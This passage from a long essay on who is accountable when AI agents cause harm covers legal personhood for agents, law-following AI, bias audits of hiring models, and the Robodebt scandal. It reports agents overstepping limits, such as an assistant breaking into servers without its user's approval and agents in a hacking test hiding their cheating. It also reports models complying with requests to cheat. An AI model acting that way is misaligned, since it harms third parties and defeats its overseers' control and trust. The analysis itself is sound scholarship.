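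A victim gains little from suing a defendant with no money. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave to do business with. The fund's value limited the owner's liability. An AI agent might have money in escrow (held by a third party) or insurance against the harm it could cause.

The agent would also need a registered identity that it couldn't transfer. If banks and customers dealt only with registered agents, the registration itself would be valuable, and a court could take it away. Someone would still have to receive legal documents and appear in court on the agent's behalf.

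Suppose a bookkeeping agent has 50,000 in escrow and 500,000 of insurance, and its error costs strangers 800,000. They would recover 550,000 and have nobody to sue for the remaining 250,000. If an ordinary company had been liable, they could have pursued its other assets.

It also matters who provided the 50,000. If a company did, the victims can already sue that company, and the agent's status adds little. The status would help more when victims have nobody else to sue, but the agents in those cases are the least likely to have a deposit or an entry in the register, especially if somebody built them to steal.

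Leibo and colleagues reply that registration could be a condition of doing business. The companies that run the underlying models, as well as other agents, would check each agent's credentials and refuse service to any that a court had removed from the register. This could be effective against an agent that depends on a commercial model, but much less so against one that runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer. A company can also cut off an agent's access whether or not the agent is a legal person.

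### Legal duties without personhood

An AI agent can be given duties without being made a legal person. Supporters of "law-following AI" want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, even when a user tells them to. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* illustrate the proposal with agents that can do anything at a computer as competently as a human expert.

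Under this proposal an agent would have legal duties but no rights, roughly the opposite of young children, who have many rights and few duties. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes this status, called "legal actorship", as the proposal's central innovation and compares it to that of Spanish entities without legal personality, such as an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted, which can owe tax.

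Such a duty would give courts a clearer standard in the case of Alice's assistant, which broke into a cloud company's servers to book her a class. Even if no person had broken a hacking law, a court could ask whether the assistant had done something the law forbids and whether its provider had built it well enough to refuse. The assistant still couldn't compensate anyone. The main benefits would be preventing some break-ins and defining what a careful developer must do.

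Teaching agents the law may be easier than getting them to follow it. Alice's assistant apparently understood that she wanted to approve actions like the hack, but it went ahead without her approval. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test tried to hide their cheating, so good behaviour in a test may not prove much about how an agent will behave elsewhere. Many errors also aren't obviously illegal. The benefits agent that counted an insurance payout as income might have concluded that it was applying the rules correctly.

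### Pomeranians and wolves

A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center starts from the law on animals, which, like AI systems, can hurt people without being legal persons. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that medieval English law regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and tried to eliminate wolves. The group likewise sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Most of the examples below come from Jordi Weinstock, a member of the group who teaches at Harvard Law School, in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

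| | An owner can answer for it | No owner can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: military AI, or a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that can empty a stranger's crypto wallet |

Singapore's discussion paper describes a firm whose agents buy goods, and these agents clearly have an owner. Weinstock considers an agent with access to money much more dangerous, which would move these agents towards the pit bull. But the firm's right to cancel purchases within a week reduces the danger, so they probably belong with the Pomeranians. The self-funding agent whose owner has died would be a wolf if it could move large sums, or a fox if it only posted misleading advice.

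The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify because Weinstock's measure of "domesticity" covers both an agent's relationship to a responsible party and how far anyone can control the agent. Harvard Magazine presents the break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned the agents, accepted responsibility and shut down the main model, so the case was more like that of an escaped pit bull. OpenAI was responsible for its agents but had lost control of them. A responsible party gives victims someone to seek compensation from, but preventing another break-in requires control over the agents.

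The framework's most useful proposal is a digital "dog tag" that would identify an agent's owner and permissions. A bank could refuse agents without one, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. The tags would have to be mandatory, since companies may prefer not to use them. Perplexity, for example, declined to make its shopping assistant identify itself to Amazon.

Weinstock suggests handling wolves through insurance pools paid for by the industry, government compensation funds, or liability like a corporation's. He prefers the word "incorporation" to "personhood". His framework therefore gives agents no legal status of their own in most cases but leaves the option open for the hardest ones. An insurance pool could pay the victims of an untraceable agent without giving the agent legal status, much as funds in many countries compensate people injured by untraced drivers.

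### Copies, shell companies and moral standing

Punishment may have little effect on an agent that can copy itself under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which a dishonest owner sets up to carry on an old business without its debts. They propose recording which agent created which, and putting the creations of a punished agent on probation. They also cite an argument that the threat of losing property can deter an agent that owns some.

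The records could help, at least for registered agents. The argument about property is more speculative, because it assumes that the agent's training makes it act to protect its money. But even if punishment doesn't deter the agent, taking it offline prevents further harm, and taking its money can compensate victims.

The danger of shielding the makers from liability is more serious. In 1966 New York's highest court heard a case against Carlton, a taxi owner who had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs had sued Carlton personally. The court held that dividing the business this way did not by itself make him personally liable, although it let the pedestrian file an amended complaint. A company with 10,000 agents could do the same if each agent were a separate legal person with a small fund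 to pay claims.

Proponents can answer that every agent would need adequate insurance and that its makers would remain liable too. They could also reserve the status for agents without an identifiable owner, but if that status limited anyone's liability, it would reward owners for hiding. The best rule would make any owner who was later identified liable for the full loss. Legislators could then create a new defendant without shielding the existing ones, although the agent's own fund would still have to be large enough to justify a lawsuit.

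Giving an AI agent legal status would not imply that it has moral standing (that its own interests matter morally), although some people fear it would. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that the river is conscious. Leibo and colleagues similarly think an agent could be subject to punishment without having the right to vote.

But their reply is less reassuring than it first appears, because they believe communities also confer moral personhood rather than discover it. They expect people's attachment to AI companions to create political pressure for rights. Someone who thinks moral standing depends on the capacity to suffer can accept a limited legal status for AI systems without sharing that view. Anyone who thinks AI systems might suffer should also worry about giving them duties without rights, particularly under a scheme modelled on Roman slavery.

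### Where a legal status would add something

Giving AI systems a legal status of their own would not have improved accountability for the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are identifiable companies with far more money than an agent's fund would contain, and a separate status might have given them another party to blame. The same is true of the council that uses the benefits agent and the company that sold Alice her assistant.

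An agent that steals from crypto wallets is a better candidate, but it would probably have no registered fund. Its victims mostly need investigators who can trace the money and a court that can freeze it. Courts can already act against unidentified people. In 2019 an English judge froze bitcoin paid as a ransom to unknown hackers, in a case against "persons unknown". If the courts' existing powers don't cover money that an agent controls by itself, legislators could extend them without making the agent a legal person.

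The remaining case is an agent that has lost its owner, has its own money and provides a service people depend on. A legal status could let it keep its insurance, honour its contracts and answer claims under court supervision. This would help where company liability can't, since there is no company to hold liable. But a new company could also take over the agent, and in Britain that company would need at least one human director. If none of the people who depend on the agent will accept that role, the court should probably order a gradual shutdown.

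## How AI could make organisational judgement easier to hold to account

Most AI systems have an identifiable owner, usually an organisation that was making decisions long before it had AI. AI-assisted organisational judgement means using AI to select, analyse, recommend or make decisions for which an organisation is accountable. Its defenders argue that it can be better than unaided judgement and easier to examine afterwards. They compare an AI system with the people who would otherwise do the work, while critics tend to compare it with an ideal official who reads every file and can explain every choice.

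### What people miss and forget

Suppose the council had given its 2,000 housing benefit claims to 20 caseworkers instead of an agent. They would probably read the first files of the day more carefully than the last. Some would count a one-off insurance payout as income and others wouldn't, and few would write down why. Their manager would see weekly totals, and the councillors would see whatever she put in her report.

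Organisation theorists have described these problems for decades. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, draws on research that treats attention as scarce and traces many bad decisions to people failing to notice or report a problem. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, describe the economist Oliver Williamson's 1967 argument that managers lose some control at every layer of a hierarchy.

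Research on bail in New York, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail, contributed much to the modern case for algorithms. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared the judges with an algorithm that predicted each defendant's risk. In a simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk could have cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. The reduction falls to 18.5% under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the judges jailed would have offended. The judges seemed to mistake noise for signal, so similar defendants could fare differently for no good reason.

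### Getting urgent cases seen

The best field evidence on sorting cases comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 observations at an American agency. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. They could visit only about 30% of the families and had minutes to decide on each. For a random set of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years.

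Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children whose teams could see the score, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that they spent less effort on looking up a family's history and more on what had changed since the last report. The differences in harm between racial and income groups also roughly halved, but that result was not statistically significant.

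Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers who had the algorithm's score did better than the score alone would have done. By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The social workers may have done better because they had information the algorithm lacked and discussed each case as a group.

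Sorting works only if the objective is stated and suits the job. Removal from home isn't the same as harm, and neither shows whether a visit would help. The social workers knew what went into the score, so they could allow for this. If a benefits office sorted claims by the amount of money at stake without telling its staff, a tenant facing eviction might be left until last.

Sorting can also bring suspected wrongdoing to an investigator's attention, but the evidence for this is weaker. The US Treasury said in 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in a year. That is the department's own figure, and it doesn't show how much its staff would have recovered anyway.

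### More options and shorter files

Park describes three more ways a language model could relieve managers. It can suggest options that would otherwise take a lot of searching to find, summarise long files, and answer repeated "what if" questions about a plan. For example, a head of benefits who wants to clear a backlog might consider only overtime or automation. A model could add a dozen other plans in a minute and list which tenants each would keep waiting. Park bases this argument on theories of organisation, not on observing managers.

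More options help only if the model is able to recommend them. Companies that sell models train them towards values such as safety and honesty. This limits what the models will suggest, and customers cannot see or change those limits. Park tested the effect of this training in 20 scenarios with two defensible choices each, adding context that should have changed the recommendation. He compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after it. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation in response to the context, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

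He also calculates how much the behaviour of a model that prefers one option must shift before the model recommends the other more often than not. If the model recommends its preferred option with probability *p*, the minimum shift is ½ ln(1/(4*p*(1 − *p*))), on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. This minimum is 0.51 at *p* = 0.9 and 1.61 at *p* = 0.99, so a strong preference is much harder to reverse.

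Some rigidity is useful, because a model should not recommend fraud just because someone mentions a deadline. But managers who receive ten options should know that the model may have excluded others. An organisation can check for this by running tests like Park's on its own decisions, or by putting the same question to models from different companies.

AI summaries could reduce how much information is lost between levels of an organisation. A director who can search the files directly doesn't have to rely on what three layers of managers chose to report. In the Hugging Face case, a summary that put OpenAI's sighting in May next to its alert in June might have changed the decision to let the test run, though that is speculation.

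Summaries are useful for accountability only if the original files survive and the summary points to them. The assistant that helped reviewers with debt cases met this condition by citing its evidence. Checking still takes time. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that, in an experiment with AI job interviews, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's notes as those from human-led interviews.

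### One policy for everyone

The experiment in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) is also the largest recent test of consistency. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

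| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered the ground thoroughly | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the improvement partly to consistency. Recruiters ask questions in their own ways, so differences between applicants' interviews partly reflect who interviewed them. The AI reduced that noise while still adapting to each applicant.

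The AI had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI. One of the researchers took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended, which they disclose.

The experiment supports only a limited claim, because it changed who asked the questions but left the judgement to people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) examined 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that an AI could safely make the final hiring decision.

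Consistent treatment has an advantage even when the policy is wrong. If 20 caseworkers each misjudge a few insurance payouts, nobody may ever notice a pattern. An AI agent that misjudges every payout in the same way harms more tenants, but the office learns what to look for from the first successful complaint, and can then search for the other affected tenants and repay them.

That assumes the system applies the policy it was given, and language models often don't. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese-style applications and found that all of them favoured women, even after being explicitly told to disregard the candidate's name and gender. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs. When a model had to choose between two candidates, its choice depended significantly on which résumé came first. An organisation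 can largely avoid this by having the model score candidates one at a time. Scores were also generally more reliable than a simple pass or fail at distinguishing better from worse qualifications.

### Recording the decision

Records matter most to the argument that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made after the bail study, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). The paper starts from the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. The person may lie, or may not know that they discriminated, because people often make up reasons for a choice after making it. An algorithm can be just as hard to understand from its code, but an investigator can inspect how someone built it and test what it does.

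They had a particular kind of algorithm in mind. A company gives a training program its past data and an outcome to predict, such as the revenue a salesperson will bring in, and the program produces a rule for scoring applicants. If the rule then selects fewer women, an investigator can look for the cause in four places:

1. The outcome. Past revenue may reflect which staff got the best customers.
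2. The inputs. The data may leave out something that women tend to do well on.
3. The training. The rule may predict the chosen outcome badly from the data it had.
4. The world outside. The applicants may differ because of unequal schooling, for example.

These questions could not be answered about a hiring manager's intuition, because nobody wrote down what she was trying to predict. The record also includes each time a person overrode the algorithm. Leaders gain some control too, because a board that dislikes the outcome chosen for prediction can replace it, whereas changing the habits of 131 recruiters, the number in the interview experiment, might take years.

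This half of the argument is weaker now. A retailer that asks a general-purpose language model to score job applications has not trained it on any hiring outcome. The retailer's written instructions serve as the stated objective, but the model may not follow them, and the training data belong to the developer. For systems like this, investigators depend much more on experiments.

For a single score, the records also have to include the application, the instructions, the model version and settings, and the result. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, they have to include far more. The model's explanation is a poor substitute for these records. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often diverged from the reasons they gave. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found racial and gender bias that did not appear in the models' written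 reasoning.

### Changing one fact

An invented example shows what an experiment can reveal. A retailer has a language model score applications for a warehouse job from 0 to 100 and invites everyone who scores at least 70. Amina Yusuf scores 68 and hears nothing more. She complains to a regulator, which sends an auditor.

The auditor reruns Yusuf's application 20 times, using the same model version and instructions. The scores range from 67 to 69, so her rejection was not a fluke. He then changes her name to Emily Clarke and nothing else. The scores rise to between 71 and 73, and the retailer would have invited her. With her original name restored, removing an eight-month gap in her employment adds one point and including a forklift licence adds six, so her name mattered more than the gap but less than the licence.

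One application doesn't establish a pattern, so the auditor takes 1,000 past applications from people with similar names and scores each one under both names. The decision stays the same for 940. With the English name, 45 people go from rejection to an invitation, while 15 go the other way. If names made no difference, the 60 changes should split roughly 30 to 30, give or take about four (√60 ÷ 2). The actual split is off by 15, almost four times that margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The net effect is 30 lost invitations per 1,000 applicants, which lowers the invitation rate by three percentage points.

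None of this would work on a human recruiter. The auditor could ask why she rejected Yusuf, but he couldn't have her read the application again with no memory of it, so researchers have had to test human employers from outside. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent employers fictitious résumés. Résumés with Black-sounding names got fewer callbacks than identical ones with white-sounding names. The experiment was strong evidence of discrimination in the job market, but it couldn't show whether a particular applicant had been denied an interview because of her name.

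An auditor can run the same test on a lender's system, holding income, credit score and loan size constant. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked several models to set a mortgage rate for each simulated applicant, once for each race. The gaps between races generally shrank when the models had more financial information. An auditor who gives a system less information than it normally receives could therefore overestimate its bias.

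### What the test leaves hidden

Recent audits of hiring bias in LLMs disagree. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found differences of up to 12% in interview rates once the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and culture. Instructions against bias that had worked in simple tests stopped working. But Roy and colleagues found little or no bias based on candidates' names.

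In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 pre-planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. The models almost always recognised an obvious audit as an audit, and rated otherwise identical candidates as tied, whether they differed in race or in a hobby.

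A clean result from an obvious test is therefore weak evidence. Auditors would do better to rerun real applications one at a time through the system the organisation uses, as in Yusuf's case. They should also be careful about what they conclude. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely signals only one attribute. "Amina Yusuf" may suggest a religion and a migration history as well as an ethnicity, and the test can't separate them.

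A system can still infer an applicant's demographic identity after the name is removed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models could do this from the prose of anonymised résumés, and other work in which models judged people by their dialect. If Yusuf's application mentions a mosque where she volunteers, that clue remains after her name is changed.

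A test that changes one fact also misses criteria that seem neutral but are unfair in effect. Suppose the retailer's model gives ten points for a driving licence that the job doesn't require, and recent immigrants are less likely to have one. Changing the names on applications wouldn't reveal the problem. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a test that would. They use all the available information to estimate what the decision is supposed to be about, such as how productive an applicant would be. Then they compare how often people with the same estimate but from different groups get a favourable decision. They also check how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the result.

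A study of 2.2 million police stops in New York between 2008 and 2011 found that officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Adjusting for everything the officers had recorded reduced the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. But this adjustment treats the officers' stated grounds as legitimate, and some of them, such as "furtive movements", were poor predictors of a weapon. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points.

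Police officers made all of those decisions, and the analysis was possible because they had to fill in a standard form after every stop. Some of the benefit that people credit to AI therefore comes from keeping records. An organisation could get much of that benefit without AI, although it could not rerun the decisions.

Correcting the unfairness may require information, such as race, that discrimination law often forbids decision-makers to use. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendations for Black students. An algorithm can learn that these letters understate how well those students will do only if it is given each student's race.

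### Who gets to run the test

Yusuf's auditor needed her original application, the old model version and permission to experiment. Kleinberg and colleagues insist that the law must require these things, and warn that without them discrimination could become even harder to detect. A company that rents its model from a developer may be unable to meet these requirements alone, because the developer can change or retire the version that made the decision.

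Voluntary and lightly enforced rules have a discouraging record. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether their tools count, so nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking it. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Even a proper audit under this law mainly compares selection rates between groups and does not have to rerun any applications.

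Even once the EU AI Act's duty to keep logs applies, it won't give a rejected applicant the right to experiment with the system.

Outsiders can do some tests with less access. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) compared the returns an online lender earned on loans to different groups. If a lender earns more on loans to women than to men, it is charging women too much for the risk they pose. At equal risk, women paid higher rates than men on average, while Black borrowers paid lower rates than other groups. The method doesn't need all the information that the lender's algorithm used, which makes it practical for a regulator. But American law bars lenders from collecting applicants' race or sex for loans other than mortgages, so the researchers had to infer both. They could also assess only the price of loans, not who got one, so their results would miss any applicant the lender wrongly turned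 away.

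## How AI could weaken accountability and control inside organisations

An organisation can keep excellent records of its decisions while its leaders understand less and less about how it makes them. Critics of AI-assisted judgement fear that leaders will remain accountable in name for decisions they did not reach themselves and cannot explain.

### From advice to decision

Suppose the council's chief executive asks an AI system how to clear the backlog of benefit claims. The system offers four plans, each with costs and a fluent justification, and recommends letting an AI agent decide most claims overnight. She accepts the recommendation after a short discussion. She has made a real choice, but only among the plans the system offered.

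The chief executive's deputies used to bring plans of their own. The system can produce a plan in a minute, while the deputies need a week, so after a while nobody asks them for one. The system's recommendations start to arrive in a batch with the other committee papers, and the committee approves them together. Two years later, the deputies who could have found the flaws in a plan have left or are out of practice, and their successors have never had to write one. When a councillor asks why the council didn't simply hire ten temporary caseworkers, the chief executive can read out the system's justification but can't say whether anybody considered the idea.

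In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. Park argues that an AI system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign everything off. This is the strongest version of the critics' case because it can happen without anyone being lazy or breaking a rule, while each step saves time. Park also suspects, but has not tested, that organisations will hand over their most contested decisions first, because a technical answer lets them avoid an argument, and will then get worse at settling arguments themselves.

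Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how a decision process can fail even if everyone involved is competent. For example, an analyst might write that an AI agent that processes claims overnight will save 2 million a year if it gets fewer than 1% of unusual claims wrong, but that nobody has tested whether it does. An AI summary keeps the saving and the condition but leaves out the lack of testing. A manager's briefing keeps only the saving, and the committee approves the agent. Hill calls this loss of assumptions, doubts and dissent "qualification attrition". It produces a "formation-authorisation gap" between the grounds needed for a sound decision and the grounds the approver can see and question.

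This is a theory, and Hill reports no data of his own. He accepts that the problem is older than AI, and that a short summary can preserve important conditions that are hard to find in a long report. An organisation could test the theory on itself by listing the conditions in an original analysis and counting how many reach the final paper.

The evidence that managers lose the skill to challenge a system is thin. Hill discusses a 2025 survey that linked knowledge workers' confidence in generative AI to how much critical thinking they reported, but he warns that it can't show that AI caused a decline. The best evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational,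 so something else may have caused the drop, and spotting growths is a very different skill from judging a budget. A manager's skill would also be harder to measure, so an organisation might not notice it declining.

### Options the model will not recommend

The chief executive could ask for more plans, but she may run into the rigidity that Park attributes to alignment training, in which developers teach models values such as safety. In one of his 20 scenarios, a food factory finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing while it monitors the levels, or halt production and look for the source. Park ran each scenario 50 times with neutral wording, and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders' demands, looming bankruptcy and competition. He counted how often pressure changed the majority recommendation from the cautious option to the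 less cautious one.

| Model | Scenarios in which it first favoured the cautious option | Recommendations reversed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model ever changed its recommendation on physical safety or honesty. They differed most when third parties would be harmed, where GPT changed its recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. An organisation that chooses a supplier is therefore also choosing, probably without knowing it, the trade-offs on which its AI adviser will change its recommendation.

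In a second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups with a stake in eight business decisions. The version without alignment training put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. With alignment training, those figures were 28% and 42%. The rankings remained about as far from equal treatment as before, so the training had mostly replaced one set of priorities with another.

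The reversal figures probably exaggerate the harm. Untrained Llama chose the cautious option about half the time overall, so some of its apparent flexibility may have come from having no strong preference, which would make its choices easy to change. The commercial models were small, and Park deliberately kept his prompts simple. The problem for accountability is that a board may mistake advice that the supplier largely determined in advance for a judgement about the board's own situation. Park recommends repeating such tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

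### Delegation and dishonesty

Managers may also find it convenient not to know how a system reaches its goal. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

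In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. They could instruct it in one of three ways:

| How the participant reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each result | About 95% |
| Through rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
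| Through examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating feel less wrong because nobody had to tell the program to lie.

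The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect, though, because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest. About 14% of people choosing a setting at random would have counted as honest, while people writing rules at random almost never would have. The main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, so the effect is probably real.

In a third experiment, participants gave written instructions, which is closer to how people use AI agents. There was no evidence that they asked AI models to cheat more often than they asked other people, but the models complied much more often than people did. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many people refused the same request, although obeying would have earned them money.

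The same team repeated this experiment with a different task, in which participants declared earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. This time participants asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines, wanting them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% when instructing a person.

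Warnings helped, and the most effective was an explicit ban on the specific misconduct, placed at the end of the user's instruction. General reminders about fairness had much less effect on the three newer models. All four models are now old, and later ones may behave differently. The stakes were also tiny. Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish, and *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found the opposite in a game where a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss.

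The way managers instruct an AI agent can affect how easily they can deny responsibility for what it does. A head of benefits might tell an agent to "cut overpayments by 5 million" without saying how. If the agent then treats every unclear payment as income, she can truthfully say she never asked for that. She would find it harder to say so if she had to write down how the agent should treat unclear payments.

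### Accountability sinks

In a 2025 Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense*, the writer and former banking regulator Dan Davies defines an "accountability sink" as a mechanism that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel where a distant executive cuts the cleaning staff to save money. A guest arrives to find the room isn't ready. The receptionist can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to reach the executive.

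An accountability sink breaks the link between the people a decision affects and the people who could change it. In his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Davies proposes as a law that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. The tenant whose benefit stopped could spend a week talking to sympathetic people, including the clerk, the switchboard operator and the supplier's help desk staff, without reaching anyone who could restart her payments.

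Unlike in a responsibility gap, somebody may plainly deserve the blame for what happens in a sink, but the complaint never gets to them.

Davies set out to write a book about bad managers, then decided that some accountability sinks are necessary. People want judges to follow written law instead of their own preferences, and no large organisation could have one person answer for every choice. A commenter on the forum post *Accountability sinks* adds that people are less afraid to make decisions when they know an honest mistake won't ruin them. Insurance reassures drivers in a similar way.

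Davies therefore cares less about finding someone to punish than about repairing the broken link. He borrows a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems: a system must be at least as complex as whatever it tries to control. If a complaint form has only six tick boxes, people can't use it to report a seventh kind of error. The council could meet his standard without disciplining anyone if complaints changed how the agent works. But an organisation can receive feedback and ignore it, so Bovens had good reason to include consequences in his definition of accountability.

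### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of an organisation ignoring feedback. It used fixed rules, not machine learning, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, had long compared recipients' reported earnings with tax records. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer took part in every investigation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017).

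An online system took over much of this work in July 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* describes how it matched the two sets of records and asked recipients to confirm or correct their income. If they didn't respond, or left gaps, the system could spread their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for six months, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging gives $500 in every fortnight, including those in which the person correctly reported earning nothing, so the system would calculate a debt the person didn't owe.

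AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the Robodebt scheme, which found that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". Recipients had to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The scheme wrongly took some $721 million from around 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*.

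LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that in January and February 2015, before the Robodebt scheme began, the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, that the plan needed a change in the law. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed to develop a proposal, in a document that mentioned that the law might need to change. The Royal Commission found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading. The scheme continued until November 2019, despite tribunal decisions against income averaging, inquiries and, by the end of 2016, heavy public criticism.

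Sanctions came late and were mostly light. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that Australia's public service commission found 12 officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the human services department, had failed to ensure that anyone sought legal advice and had created a culture that stopped people raising problems. PS News reports that she and her successor, Renée Leon, escaped sanctions because they had already left the public service. Some officials who were still employed there received reprimands, fines or demotions.

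The Royal Commission also referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings on 11 March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of the officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading the other department in 2015 and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

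Automation mostly explains how the Robodebt scheme reached so many people so quickly. It also removed the officer who might have asked a former employer for payslips. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the rules as "extremely rigid". But officials chose to rely on averages, which would have been just as unlawful if they had done it by hand. The scheme lasted more than three years because of how people managed it. They misled the cabinet and the ombudsman, and left it running after tribunals had rejected its method. Even an ideal computer system would not have corrected these failures.

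### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

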